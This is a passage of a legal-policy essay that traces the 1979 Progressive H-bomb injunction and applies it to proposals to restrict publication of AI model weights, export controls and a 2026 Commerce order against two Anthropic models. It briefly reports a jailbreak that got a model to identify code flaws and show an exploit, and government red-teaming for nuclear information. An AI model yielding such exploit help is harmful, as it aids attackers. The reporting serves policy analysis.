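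Warren decided that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain. He could not tell from the affidavits whether any foreign scientist or intelligence agent had obtained the data, and he called this a matter of "conjecture". He added that releasing information once should not bind the government if it later finds that further release would endanger national security.

This position has some merit. A report on a shelf in New Mexico is much less public than a magazine article, and if no foreign agent ever opened it, the secret was still worth keeping. It would be odd for one official's mistake to end the government's power to protect a weapon design.

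But *Knopf* was a poor precedent to rely on, because Marchetti had promised to keep secrets and Morland had not. The reasoning in *Knopf* also favors the magazine. The weapons designers' progress report, which the government had declassified and put on display, was too authoritative for anyone who found it to dismiss as rumor. Morland was the sort of outsider whose guesses the Fourth Circuit expected readers to discount, at least until the government vouched for his accuracy.

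Warren also seems to have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He wrote that there was "no showing" that the injunction had become ineffectual, as if the magazine had to prove that foreign governments had read the reports. But the Supreme Court had put a heavy burden on the government in 1971. If nobody could say whether other countries already had the information, the government had not shown that Morland's article would surely do damage.

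Warren's treatment of the press articles is more convincing. In March he had considered radiation coupling the only concept that was still secret. He now found only one statement in the Sentinel relevant to it, which was general and presented as speculation, and he thought the same of the articles in Fusion. He distinguished specifying the three key concepts from merely mentioning many ideas that might or might not matter. This is sensible because it depends on what a reader could learn, and a correct answer is less useful when it is mixed with wrong ones.

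Warren ended the order by finding that publication would "likely" violate section 2274(b) of the Atomic Energy Act and would "likely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable injury. Despite his revised findings in May, he again found only that injury was probable. He also issued a secret opinion, which Morland and the editors could not get permission to read.

### A slow appeal

The magazine could have gotten a higher court's ruling sooner. The defendants appealed in April but did not press for a fast hearing until June 15, just before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, began its summer recess. When a judge there refused part of the request, they asked the Supreme Court to order the appeals court to speed up the case.

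On July 2, 1979, in *Morland v. Sprecher*, the U.S. Supreme Court denied the defendants' request for a faster appeal. In an unsigned opinion, the Court blamed the defendants for the delay. They had waited two weeks to file their notice of appeal, suggested an 89-day schedule for written arguments, asked for three more weeks, and raised no objection to a hearing on September 10. They then took 81 days to file their opening brief. The Court concluded that they had given up whatever right they might have had to a quick decision. A dissenting justice thought that appellate courts should promptly review the reasons for a ban on publication, and that the appeals court had taken too long.

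The Court expressed no view on whether the injunction was lawful, so *Morland v. Sprecher* gives Warren's ruling no support. But it does show that a provisional order can last half a year. In 1971, by contrast, the Supreme Court gave the newspapers a final answer fifteen days after the first restraining order.

By the time the appeal was ready, most of the press had come to support the magazine. On March 11, The New York Times had called a week or two of restraint "a tolerable price," but two weeks later it argued that the government had failed to prove its case. It eventually joined a brief supporting the defendants, as did the American Society of Newspaper Editors. Scientific American and a group of magazines that included The Nation and Playboy filed briefs of their own.

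According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the government also changed its position, moving away from the Pentagon Papers test and arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. Warren, by contrast, had accepted that the injunction infringed on the magazine's freedom of speech but thought the danger justified it. If technical information had no protection, the government would not have needed to prove any particular degree of danger. The Chicago Tribune objected that in a technological age the most important public questions often depend on technical disputes. The appeals court never ruled on the government's argument.

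Three judges heard the appeal in mid-September, but within days their decision no longer mattered. DeVolpi and colleagues give the hearing's date as September 13 in one place and September 14 in another.

### The Hansen letter

Charles Hansen was a 32-year-old computer programmer in Mountain View, California, who had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first design the Department classified would win.

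Hansen drew up his own design and described it in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He had not seen Morland's article and wanted to show how much an amateur could work out. He also asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent people who he claimed had given away weapons secrets. The Department classified the letter and obtained a temporary restraining order to stop the Daily Californian from printing it.

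That order did not stop anyone else. On Sunday, September 16, the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper in The Progressive's home city, printed the letter in full. The Chicago Tribune had already told government officials that it would publish parts of the letter and challenged them to go to court.

The next day, the Justice Department announced that it would seek dismissal of the orders against both The Progressive and the Daily Californian, according to a news report from that week, *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. It also said it would look into prosecuting people for violating the court orders or the Atomic Energy Act. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said the case had cost $150,000 in legal fees so far and called the financial effect "catastrophic".

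The government said it withdrew because Hansen had let the secret out. This is hard to reconcile with its dismissal, before Warren in June, of everything except the two Los Alamos reports as a "literature of speculation". Hansen was a hobbyist with no official standing, so under *Knopf* his letter would not have put anything in the public domain. One could answer that the letter was more complete than the earlier articles and the Department had confirmed its importance by classifying it. But the Department had also classified the letter to Glenn, and the government did not drop the case when seven newspapers printed that letter in full.

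DeVolpi and colleagues think the government was relieved that it could end the case without weakening the born-secret reading of the Act. They had helped the defense, so they are not neutral, but the timing is consistent with their view, because three appeals judges had just heard the case and might have ruled against the government.

The Progressive wanted a ruling. Its editors wrote in *Wrestling with Leviathan* that they were "vigorously resisting" the government's motion to declare the case moot and keep some of the court papers secret permanently. Federal courts normally decide only live disputes, and once the government no longer wanted to stop the article, there was nothing left to order. But courts can make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and tend to end before a higher court can review them. The Supreme Court had done so in 1976, when it ruled on an expired order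 against reporters in Nebraska. The magazine therefore had a respectable argument for a ruling, but it did not get one.

On October 1, 1979, the Seventh Circuit dismissed both appeals from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The published entry, at 610 F.2d 819, contains only the case name, docket numbers, date, lower-court citation and the word "DISMISSED". The First Amendment Encyclopedia states that the Seventh Circuit also vacated, or formally canceled, the injunction. That would have been the usual practice when a case becomes moot on appeal, but the entry doesn't mention it, so the cancellation is less certain than the dismissal and its date. Either way, the injunction no longer restrained anyone. According to The Progressive, the article ran as the cover story of its November 1979 issue, and Morland says the text was unaltered.

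The criminal inquiry lasted about a year. Newspapers reported that officials suspected government scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets to the people writing about the bomb. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that they must be the Argonne suspects. On September 4, 1980, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for violating the Act or the court orders in the two cases.

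The lawsuit closed the same day with an agreement about the sealed papers, and some passages stayed secret. Duane Sewell, the assistant secretary of energy, had sworn that the article would materially shorten the time another country needed to develop a hydrogen bomb. The public version of that sentence ends in a deletion. DeVolpi and colleagues think the deleted text was Sewell's estimate of the time saved, which would have been very useful for judging the injunction.

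### How much authority the ruling has

The government had wanted a precedent. Two days after it sued, an editor at the Los Angeles Times asked Energy Secretary James Schlesinger whether the government had sued for the precedent or because of the article itself. "Both," Schlesinger replied. "Either would be sufficient."

The government got a much weaker precedent than it wanted, because a federal district court's decision does not bind any other court, or even another judge in the same district. It is at best persuasive authority, which a later judge may follow if the reasoning seems right. A preliminary ruling like this one deserves even less weight, because the judge is only predicting who will win after a full trial. No trial or appeal tested that prediction in this case.

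Anthony Lewis, a columnist for the New York Times, was more worried, writing on September 20 that the six months of restraint would remain "a dangerous precedent ready for use by other Administrations and other courts." The First Amendment Encyclopedia likewise says that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judicial decisions about classification, but names no decision that has relied on the opinion.

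Lewis was right in a practical sense. A government lawyer seeking a similar injunction can cite the March ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, which decided that printing an article counts as disclosing Restricted Data and that the Act was constitutional as applied. Without that ruling, the lawyer would have little more than the text of section 2280 and some remarks by Supreme Court justices. The order against the Daily Californian also suggests that a court may readily grant a short restraining order when the government warns about hydrogen bombs, even after a first injunction has started to fail.

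The publisher's lawyer could point out in reply that Warren did not know about the Los Alamos reports when he found in March that the article contained a concept that was not public. The injunction did not keep the concept secret for even six months. The Seventh Circuit never decided whether the Act covers publication at all, or whether Congress can authorize the kind of order the Supreme Court refused to allow in 1971. A careful judge would probably treat the *Progressive* opinion as an example of how another judge handled a frightening case in a hurry, and would work through the constitutional question afresh.

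Congress could have settled some of this. A House subcommittee held hearings in 1980, and in December its parent committee issued a report called *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the government had classified communications by nine reputable people, three of them private citizens, who had all acted in good faith. McCloskey introduced a bill to narrow the Act in several ways:

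- Restricted Data would cover information "describing" atomic weapons, where the Act says "concerning".
- It would exclude anything that someone had already published, or that a writer had derived from published information.
- Congress would repeal clause (b) of section 2274, leaving only the crime that requires intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The bill would have protected Morland if a court accepted that his article came from published sources. Congress did not adopt it, so the definition of Restricted Data is still as broad as it was when Warren applied it. A government lawyer might argue, weakly, that Congress knew about the ruling and chose to leave it alone, but most bills fail, for many reasons, and congressional inaction cannot make a law constitutional.

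### Private inventions

The government has also applied the doctrine to companies with new technology. The best-known example is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that an Australian company developed. The secretary of energy designated it as Restricted Data in 2001, under the 1998 rule on private information.

Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, later corrected its report that SILEX was the only case in which the government had classified privately generated information under the Act. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the Department of Energy's classification office, knew of at least one other, involving a technology similar to AVLIS, a method that separates isotopes by shining lasers on a vapor of atoms. Bryan Siebert, a former director of the same office, recalled that the government had also classified some of the laser fusion technology that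 a private company, KMS Fusion, developed in the early 1970s. Both officials were speaking from memory, so there could be more cases.

Weston-Dawkes said the government had a long history of approaching people in the private sector about work that needed review. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to inform the agency once a process had been demonstrated, so that it could give guidance on classification. This is a fairly gentle use of a drastic law, and it probably works because such companies are few, easy to find and often in need of the government's goodwill. A company with a valuable process also has its own reasons not to publish the details. These cases show that the government can classify private inventions in practice, but in none of them did a court rule on whether it can stop an unwilling inventor from publishing.

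Secrecy News distinguishes SILEX, which was new, from the ideas in Morland's article, which government scientists had developed and the government had classified decades earlier. The Act treats both as born secret, but the distinction matters for *Progressive* as a precedent because Warren never had to decide whether the government can claim a secret it never had. A private company's model weights would be new in the same way as SILEX.

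John Aristotle Phillips's bomb design is sometimes mentioned alongside Morland's. In 1976 Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, used public sources to design a fission bomb for a physics paper supervised by Freeman Dyson. The paper is good evidence that a student could get surprisingly far, but it led to no court ruling on the Act, so it adds nothing to the Act's legal authority.

### What harm the publication did

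Sewell had sworn that a faster foreign weapons program would cause "immediate, clear, and irreparable" harm. About 24 years after the lawsuit, Morland pointed out that the world still had the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers as in 1979: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. He concluded that the government's witnesses had proved wrong.

Morland was a defendant, and his count depends on the word "acknowledged". India announced in 1998 that it had tested a thermonuclear device, though outside experts have disputed whether it worked as intended. North Korea announced a hydrogen bomb test in 2017. Neither test is evidence that the article helped, since they came 19 and 38 years after it appeared, when weapons designers had many other sources. The article's effect is also hard to separate from that of Hansen's letter, the Los Alamos reports or the government's own affidavits.

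No new country announced a hydrogen bomb for almost two decades, which is evidence against the claim of *immediate* harm. It is much weaker evidence against Warren's narrower worry that the article might save some country time. A program that saved a year would look the same from outside as one that did not, and few countries were trying to build a hydrogen bomb.

Some people thought publication might even have helped. Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article, but took this back in a 1984 book, *Weapons and Hope*. Dyson now thought the article had taken the mystery and scientific glory out of bomb design, so that first-rate scientists would no longer drive the arms race, and that this was probably why the number of countries with nuclear weapons had stopped growing. George Stanford, one of the Argonne physicists, had made nearly the opposite prediction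 before the lawsuit, warning the editors that removing the mystique might prompt somebody to start a weapons program. Both were guessing about the motives of scientists and governments, and Dyson's explanation looks weaker now that Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons.

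## What existing United States law already allows

No federal statute lets officials forbid the publication of model weights simply because a model is dangerous. Two laws come closest, though neither fits published weights well. The Atomic Energy Act might apply to a model that reveals nuclear weapons information. Export law is broader, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic, which then took two of its Claude models offline.

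In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues reviewed the federal powers that might apply to advanced AI and concluded that these could not support a complete licensing system. They expected the government to use export rules more, which it has since done. They thought it "somewhat unlikely" that officials would build a licensing system on the Atomic Energy Act without new legislation.

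### Nuclear secrets inside a model

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Act may already apply to some AI models. They think that if the public can retrieve nuclear weapons information from a model's weights, the weights may be born secret from the moment training encoded that information. They leave open whether the secrecy would cover the whole model or only the weights responsible for the nuclear information.

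Zhang and Henderson treat closed models differently because the developer can filter the answers. They think that if the filters work, only the model's outputs might be born secret, not the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model has no such protection.

The Act's wording gives this argument some support. The definition covers "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons, and weights are data in the ordinary sense. It should not matter that nobody can read them, since a bomb design is still a bomb design when it is encrypted. The criminal ban also covers "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", so a prosecutor would not have to prove that the weights are themselves Restricted Data. If anyone can get a weapon design by asking the model the right question, the weights seem to incorporate that design.

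The argument works best for memorized material, such as a passage from a leaked report that a model can repeat. It is much weaker for a model that has learned enough physics to work out a design it has never seen. Its weights give it the ability to produce a secret, but a good physics library gives a clever reader the same ability, and nobody treats the library as Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson recognize that AI systems able to reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research raise the separate question of when the synthesis of information becomes classified.

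For outputs, they think there is a high chance that an answer combining public facts would count as communicating Restricted Data. That follows from Judge Warren's reasoning about Morland's article. When a closed model answers a question, the developer's server sends the answer to the user, which looks like communication. When someone runs a downloaded model, their own computer produces the answer and the developer sends nothing. The user may not have broken the law either, because a private person may create Restricted Data as long as they don't pass it on. Oddly, then, unless the weights themselves incorporate the secret, the Act would restrict a developer that keeps its model closed more than one that releases the weights.

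Zhang and Henderson's line between open and closed models is also difficult to find in the statute. The statute defines Restricted Data by subject matter, so if the weights incorporate it on a public website, they also incorporate it on the company's own server. A filter affects whether the developer discloses any of that data to customers, not whether the weights contain it. The company might still be breaking the law by giving the weights to engineers who lack security clearances, or to the cloud provider that runs its computers.

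Read literally, the Act could make a whole model secret because it contains one unreleased fact about bombs, even if people have already downloaded the model. Treating only the responsible weights as secret would be more moderate but impractical, because a model's information about a subject is usually spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. A court would probably look for a way to avoid making the whole model secret, and the simplest is to hold that the Act applies only to a model's output.

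In any case, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy would first have to sign a designation for the weights under the department's 1998 rule on private information.

According to Bullock and colleagues, the Department could also issue regulations stating that models that fail certain safety criteria are likely to be capable of producing Restricted Data, and require permits for those models under its existing system. But the existing permits are for people who want access to Restricted Data, and the Department would be using them to license a product because of the information it might produce. Bullock and colleagues expect that a developer could challenge such a system as a prior restraint, and they cite *Progressive* as a sign that the law is unsettled.

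### What a developer has reason to believe

Prosecuting a developer who meant no harm would depend on the reason-to-believe requirement. AI developers often publish warnings about their own products, and Zhang and Henderson think prosecutors could use these against them. They cite an October 2024 statement in which Anthropic referred to its earlier warning that advanced models "might pose real risks" in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. The company said it now believed it was "substantially closer" to such risks.

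A warning like this is weak evidence because it is only a forecast that models in general *might* pose a risk, across several kinds of weapon. The Act's test is whether the developer had reason to believe that somebody *will* use particular data in a harmful way. A test report would be far stronger evidence if it showed that the model about to be released gives correct, unpublished answers about weapon design.

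Publishing the weights would make the rest of the government's case easier to prove. The developer knows that people all over the world will download them, and an advantage to any foreign nation is enough to meet the legal standard. If the model's information would help a weapons program, the developer could hardly claim that it didn't expect a foreign government to use it.

Zhang and Henderson also rely on Warren, who seemed to assume that the magazine had "reason to believe" once he had found the article dangerous. They consider it "not a far stretch" for a court to assume the same of a developer. But Warren's reasoning for this assumption was thin, and in a criminal trial the government would have to prove "reason to believe" to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Bullock and colleagues think it might be difficult to establish before a model's release, which is the only time an injunction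 would be much use.

If courts accepted published warnings as evidence, a company that tests its model for nuclear information and reports what it finds would be in more legal danger than a company that never looks. The test is objective, so a court could still hold the second company to what any competent developer would have known, but proving that is harder than citing a company's own written statement.

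### Testing with the Energy Department

A company's staff usually cannot tell whether a model contains a nuclear secret, because they would need to know the secret to recognize it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has specialists who can. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year, deliberately trying to get dangerous information out of it. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

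The government has long handled private nuclear technology through informal cooperation of this kind. The method suits a large company with a closed model, because the company can add a filter or retrain the model if testers find a problem. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private conversations will be enough once smaller developers reach the same level. They want the government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test their models, especially open ones. A bill that Deseret News (2026) describes would formally establish a testing team and have the Department's laboratories check models before public release.

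Tests would also weaken the legal defense of a developer that published weights after government scientists had shown it the model's answers. Its defense would be much worse than that of The Progressive's editors, because officials had only told them that their article contained Restricted Data.

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear matters, so it would not help with the other dangers people worry about. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often had more biological expertise than human experts. A model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers without containing any Restricted Data. Even if Zhang and Henderson are right about the law, the Act would block publication of such a model only if it also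 contained Restricted Data, and the developer could then try to remove that data and publish the rest.

The Act might even hinder other regulation. Zhang and Henderson point out that federal law may bar states from regulating nuclear information, which would have been a problem for parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models.

### Export controls and the exemption for published weights

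Export controls cover more than nuclear information. They restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act (Cremean, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a license to export a controlled item, and giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

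In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the list of controlled items. The rule did not apply to published weights, so a company would have needed a license to send its weights privately to some foreign customers, but not to post them publicly online. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying that it "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

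The exemption follows a principle older than the AI rule, though it seems backwards from a safety standpoint. Section 734.7 of the regulations already excludes software widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay traces this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

Section 734.7 clearly protects people who pass on weights that are already public, but it less clearly protects the developer who first uploads them. Commerce could argue that the weights are unpublished, and so subject to control, until the upload is complete. The better reading is probably that the section also permits the first upload, since otherwise it would protect everyone except the publisher.

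If Commerce required licenses for open-weight models, developers would have to check the identity of every user, including Americans, because they cannot let anyone download a file and also keep it from foreigners. Just Security, a law and policy site, has argued that this would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

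### The action against Fable and Mythos

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic said the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Commerce gave no details of its security concern. Khawam explains that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

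The law firm Steptoe traces the order to a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in computer code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular activity. The Harvard Law Review essay finds the legal basis shaky. One of the two provisions Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, but the restriction applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

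The larger problem is whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code for an export to occur. A user of Fable sends questions and gets answers but never sees the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

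The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The essay compares this with working out a program's source code from its machine code, which is also possible with effort. The regulations, however, do not treat giving the machine code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the government's case that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability it exists to control. This is a persuasive argument that the law covers the model, but it does not show that answering a question exports the model.

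According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release, because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model. Commerce would therefore have a stronger argument that a developer publishing weights was exporting something, but it would have to get past the exclusion for published software. It could still try, by sending an "is informed" letter to a developer that had announced a release date.

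Such a letter would be more convenient than the injunction the government had to seek in 1979. In June 2026 officials sent a letter, and two models were unavailable worldwide within ninety minutes. The ninety-minute figure comes from *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a later lawsuit over secrecy.

No court had approved the order when Anthropic obeyed it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, arguing among other things that a separate economic sanctions law protects Fable as informational material. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, which may leave the courts with nothing to decide, much as happened in Morland's case.

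The letter worked so quickly because Anthropic still had the only copies that mattered. A lawyer at Paul, Weiss warned that government action after a release will not always succeed, particularly with open-source models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, it could have fully obeyed the letter and people would have kept using the model.

### The unpublished review framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He directed agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models". He also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model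 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order is a poor basis for a ban on publishing weights. It provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. An executive order also cannot give the government powers over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has given it. A developer would not break any law merely by ignoring the framework.

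In practice, a company might not feel free to refuse. *Government control of AI has begun*, a Transformer article about a White House request to Anthropic over Mythos, pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In the summer, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to only about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. It said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

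The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished, but would not publish it. Although the framework was not classified, an official told reporters this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials described it to the leading AI companies, and accounts from people who knew its contents soon reached the press.

According to these accounts, the framework does not cover American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news agency report based on American coverage, gives the most detail. Developers would submit only closed American models that tests showed to have the most advanced cyber capabilities. Officials and companies might disagree about what "most advanced" means, but models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify. The government might later ask for an open-weight model if its capabilities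 increased sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

Exempting open-weight models is strange if the purpose is to catch dangerous models before release, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Fable. One defense could be that the best open-weight models are some way behind the best closed ones, which would fit the reported plan to include them if they caught up. An article in Tech Policy Press agreed with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argued that this was no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk.

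Officials have sounded tougher about Chinese open models. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions would face their own legal obstacle, because the sanctions statute does not let the President control "informational materials". If that phrase covers model weights, the exemption would protect Americans who download a Chinese model.

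Protect Democracy requested the framework from four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued them on September 1. The group wants the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, the terms they agreed to and the legal authority for the program, but not the classified tests. It argues in its complaint that the government is running a secret system of regulation and has not identified a statute that authorizes it.

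Protect Democracy has a good point about accountability, since a developer outside the favored group cannot know what the government expects. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. But the lawsuit seeks only records, so even a complete win would not settle whether the government may review models or delay their release. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

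## The view that the case supports a ban on publishing dangerous weights

Banning the publication of dangerous model weights would require a new act of Congress, and *United States v. Progressive* is the best evidence that a court might uphold one. People who rely on the case argue that Congress can make a narrow class of very dangerous information secret, whoever produces it, and that courts can block its publication in advance.

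### The argument from the ruling

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes *Progressive*, which the government won, as the only case in which a court directly addressed born secrets. The ruling does not bind other courts, but a judge considering a similar law would find no contrary decision on born secrets.

A new statute would also supply the authorization from Congress that the government lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979, Judge Warren considered the existence of a statute the most vital difference between that case and Progressive. Congress could write a law on weights more carefully than it wrote the Atomic Energy Act. If the law expressly named publication and allowed injunctions only against publication, it would come closer to the "express and appropriately limited" authorization that Justice White described.

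Warren thought that combining public facts could produce a secret, and he rejected The Progressive's objection to the contrary. Developers are likely to raise much the same objection, that a model trained on public books and web pages cannot contain a secret. But a model that turns scattered papers into a working procedure has combined the facts for every user, including those without Morland's persistence.

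It was enough for Warren that the article might help a medium-size nation get a hydrogen bomb sooner, even if it did not give complete instructions for building one. AI safety researchers usually describe the danger of a model in similar terms, as the extra help it gives someone who already has textbooks and a search engine. On this view, a ban can be worthwhile even if a determined group would eventually succeed without the model.

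Supporters can add that the born-secret rule dates from 1946 and no court has struck it down. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the government rarely brings cases that would test the rule. Mark and Scher explain that a trial over leaked secrets may force prosecutors to declassify some of them as evidence, so officials often prefer to deal with leaks quietly. When they do prosecute, they tend to use other laws. For example, Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed about 150 documents to an Israeli agent, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage instead.

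Finally, supporters think weights are an easier case than the article. Morland was making a political argument about secrecy that readers could follow, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. If the public did not need technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy, as Warren thought, it would seem to need weights even less. Weights can also be used much sooner, since someone who downloads a model can run it that day, whereas a country that read Morland's article still needed an industrial base and a group of imaginative scientists to build a bomb.

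The argument about direct use is the better one, though it applies more to some dangers than others. A model might carry out much of a cyberattack itself, but someone making a pathogen would still need a laboratory and some skill. The danger from direct use would also be easier for the government to prove. Warren had to choose between physicists who disagreed about what a foreign reader might learn. A court could see the results of tests on the model itself, which would be better evidence than most of what Warren had.

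But weights are a harder case in one respect. The magazine could have published most of Morland's article without the disputed passages, while officials cannot simply strike out the dangerous part of a model. The developer might be able to retrain the model to remove that part, but until then a ban would also withhold its harmless capabilities.

### Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, makes a more careful argument for restricting very dangerous information. The article covers speech that makes it easier to commit crimes, such as bomb manuals, lock-picking guides and newspaper reports that name a witness. Volokh would protect a great deal of this speech because most such information also has lawful uses. He makes an exception for information that could help someone kill tens of thousands of people in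 one incident, such as instructions for nuclear and biological weapons.

The exception would cover private authors who had never signed a secrecy agreement with the government. Volokh accepts that, in effect, only government employees, contractors and people with official permission could then do research in these fields. They might share results with others who had clearances, but open scientific discussion would end.

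Volokh considers how likely the harm would have to be, which Warren did not. He thinks nobody can estimate the probability well enough for a court to multiply it by the size of the harm, as an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, so he tentatively supports restricting these instructions without requiring judges to estimate it. He also sees little reason to require that the harm be imminent. An imminence rule makes sense for speeches that might incite a crowd, but weapon instructions appeal to people who plan, and are just as dangerous months before an attack.

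This improves on Warren's disparity of risk argument because Volokh's threshold at least excludes most subjects from the exception. But for subjects within the exception, the government would still not have to show that anyone was likely to use the information. That is hard to reconcile with Justice Stewart's test, which requires sure and immediate damage.

Volokh acknowledges that secrecy has drawbacks. He discusses a 2001 paper on a mousepox virus that could resist a vaccine, whose methods might also work for smallpox. The paper advanced science and warned governments about a threat, but also made the threat worse. Secrecy might slow the people building defenses more than the people building weapons. It would also require more trust in the government than free speech law normally allows, and officials might gradually extend it to less dangerous subjects.

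He would accept these risks, partly because he expects judges to allow such restrictions whatever scholars think, and he cites *Progressive* as an example. He wants judges to give a narrow reason when they do. He therefore opposes treating such speech as mere conduct, or giving scientific speech less protection than political speech, because either approach would justify banning much less dangerous material. This is a problem for anyone who argues that weights are an easier case because they carry little political argument, since many scientific papers carry none.

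He thinks a rule based on intent wouldn't work well either. The Progressive did not mean to help anyone build a bomb, so a judge who wanted to stop the article would have to treat knowledge of the danger as intent. Courts could then use the same reasoning against almost any writer who knew that a few readers might misuse the work. The reason-to-believe requirement in the Atomic Energy Act carries a similar risk.

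Volokh's exception may not cover weights. He set aside the debate over whether restricting computer code counts as restricting speech, though he would apply his analysis to code if it does. Weights also differ from instructions for a single weapon, because people use the same weights to write letters and fix software. That difference may not matter under his rule. A draft of the article, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security (2005), applies the exception to extraordinarily dangerous speech even if it has valuable lawful uses.

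The threshold of harm would matter more. A model that gave amateurs real help with a contagious pathogen might meet it, but one that was good at breaking into company networks probably would not, unless the government could show that an attack might kill people on that scale. Volokh's reasoning therefore supports a ban on a few models at most, and only with good evidence about what they can do.

In *United States v. Arthur* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld a narrower restriction, a law on weapons instruction that applies when someone shares the information with a person they know intends to use it for a crime. In a passage quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect such help, even if the teacher doesn't specifically want the crime to happen. The decision adds little to the case for a publication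 ban, because a developer who posts weights for everyone doesn't usually know that any particular person plans a crime.

### Classifying research and licensing weights

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher have worked out how Congress might use the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI. Mark is at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations concerned with AI risk. They examine two policies: classifying AI research, and requiring a license to train or release a model. They call both policies sound but don't specifically endorse them as priorities. They use the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent only for classifying research.

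They compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. By that comparison, controlling finished models is not enough, because a published training method could help others build a dangerous model. Certain agencies would gain authority to classify different forms of AI research, and anyone who published classified work would face consequences like those for revealing other government secrets.

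Supporters of a ban see the Atomic Energy Act as a template because it covers research that the government neither owns nor paid for, including work at universities. They also suggest copying its procedure for releasing information.

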